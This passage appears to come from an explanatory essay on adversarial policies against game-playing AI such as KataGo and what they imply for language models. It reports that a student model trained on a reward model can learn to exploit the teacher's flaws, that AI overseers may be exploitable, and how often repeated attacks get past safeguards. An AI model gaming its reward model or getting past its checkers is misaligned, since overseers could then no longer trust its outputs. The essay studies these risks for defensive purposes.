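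The restriction to avoidable collisions matters because a car can force a crash that no driver could avoid, and such a crash isn't evidence of a fault in the victim. These cars could have avoided the collisions, so they evidently had a fault of their own, and self-play can't have caused it. Training by imitation leaves a similar gap, because ordinary driving contains few examples of one car trying to hit another.

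How much this adds to the Go result depends on how well the cars drove in normal traffic. A mediocre driver may crash from lack of skill, just as the kickers missed shots at an empty goal. Still, the experiment makes it hard to blame self-play for every adversarial policy. Self-play seems to be one of several ways an agent can end up without practice in situations that an attacker can create.

### General-purpose systems

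In a 2023 lecture, Gleave asked whether the same problem will affect transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a large scale. He expected the systems that come just before it to be exploitable, but thought a superintelligence might not be. He had seen adversarial examples in nearly every kind of deep learning model, including image, audio and language models, and he regarded KataGo as evidence that high capability doesn't remove them.

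His main worry was about AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Many AI safety proposals involve training a student model against a teacher model. For example, a reward model learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and the student then learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. A fixed reward model is in much the same position as a frozen victim, because the student can try answers repeatedly and learn whatever earns a high rating. That may include answers that people would dislike.

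A student model trained on a teacher model's ratings can learn to exploit the teacher's flaws without anyone intending an attack. The student is rewarded for high ratings, much as the cyclic adversary was rewarded for beating KataGo. Gleave thought that AI assistants for safety research, automated tools for interpreting neural networks and AI overseers would probably all be exploitable in this way.

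He thought making the models robust would be very valuable but probably intractable, since researchers had made limited progress in a decade of work on the special case of small changes to images. He preferred to design the training so that it can tolerate faulty helpers. Developers can keep updating the reward model as the student changes, instead of freezing it. They can also use methods that put less pressure on the teacher, such as having the student imitate a slower and more careful process instead of maximising a score.

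The first of these measures is similar to updating the victim while the attacker is still learning, an idea Tseng and colleagues raised for Go. It should work better here than for KataGo, because the developer controls both sides of the training and nobody else can copy the reward model and train an attack against it. But each update requires new judgements from people or some other trusted source. If people can't tell that an answer is bad, their ratings won't correct the reward model.

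Language models' games against Solly are a small test of general-purpose systems as players. GPT-4.1 lost 19 units per hundred hands, while o3, which reasons at length before it answers, lost 9. The gap is larger than chance would usually produce, and Dewey and colleagues found more generally that models with more reasoning did better without help. But Solly hadn't trained to beat any of them, so these results measure ordinary skill. More search also makes KataGo play better, but it did not reliably protect KataGo from adversarial policies.

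Dewey and colleagues did notice habits that an opponent could exploit. GPT-4.1 and o3 bid according to fixed calculations, assumed that nobody was bluffing and did not adapt to their opponents' earlier play. In a three-player game with two copies of o3, each copy's bids revealed its hand to the other, and the copy best placed to use this gained 15 units per hundred rounds. The researchers expect that adaptable humans would easily beat such models, but they did not test this. Because the models were unskilled at the game, beating them would provide as little evidence about strong systems as beating the kickers did.

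A proper test would train an attacker against each of several models and compare the resources each attacker needs to succeed. If larger models or longer reasoning only increase those resources in proportion to the resources the developer uses, the strong-attack explanation would describe these models well. A drop in the success rate of one fixed set of attacks would be much weaker evidence of safety, since KataGo learned to beat its original adversary and then lost to new ones.

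*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* reports that a method related to the one behind the football results helped Meta find and reduce unsafe behaviour in its Llama 3 models. Both methods look for many different failures instead of refining one, and Tseng and colleagues recommend the same approach for Go. A repair of this kind still has to hold up against a new search aimed at the repaired model.

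### Where the comparison with a frozen Go program fails

The explanation based on self-play doesn't apply directly to language models. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which covers far more situations than games between copies of one program. This should leave fewer of the gaps that self-play leaves. Other gaps may remain, as the imitation-trained cars suggest, and human writing contains few examples of someone optimising text against that particular model.

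An attacker also has more freedom against a language model than against KataGo. A Go player can choose from at most 361 points or pass, and every stone it wastes on a trick weakens its position, whereas a person can send a language model almost any text with almost no penalty. Such text is more like the signals in Simple Push than like Go stones, because those signals also carried no penalty for the sender and let the adversary influence a victim that should have ignored them.

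Only some general-purpose systems stay frozen while an attacker practises against them. Anyone can practise in private on a model with public weights, as with KataGo. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests and change the model, but attackers may still use an exploit they learned elsewhere, as they did against FineArt and Golaxy.

KataGo must answer every move and plays its opponent on equal terms, whereas a general-purpose system can refuse a request, ask a person or pass its answer to a separate checker before the answer takes effect. These safeguards can compensate for a flawed model, provided the same attack doesn't also fool the checker. Gleave made a similar point about the defender's advantage in training, noting that developers control the game.

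Success also means something different for a safeguard than for a Go program. The most heavily defended KataGo lost about 4% of its games to a fresh adversary at 4,096 visits, which is a great improvement for a Go player. The same rate would be poor for an AI system that guards something dangerous, because a single failure may be enough to cause harm and attackers may be able to try repeatedly. An attacker who succeeds 4% of the time and can make 50 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%, of succeeding at least once.
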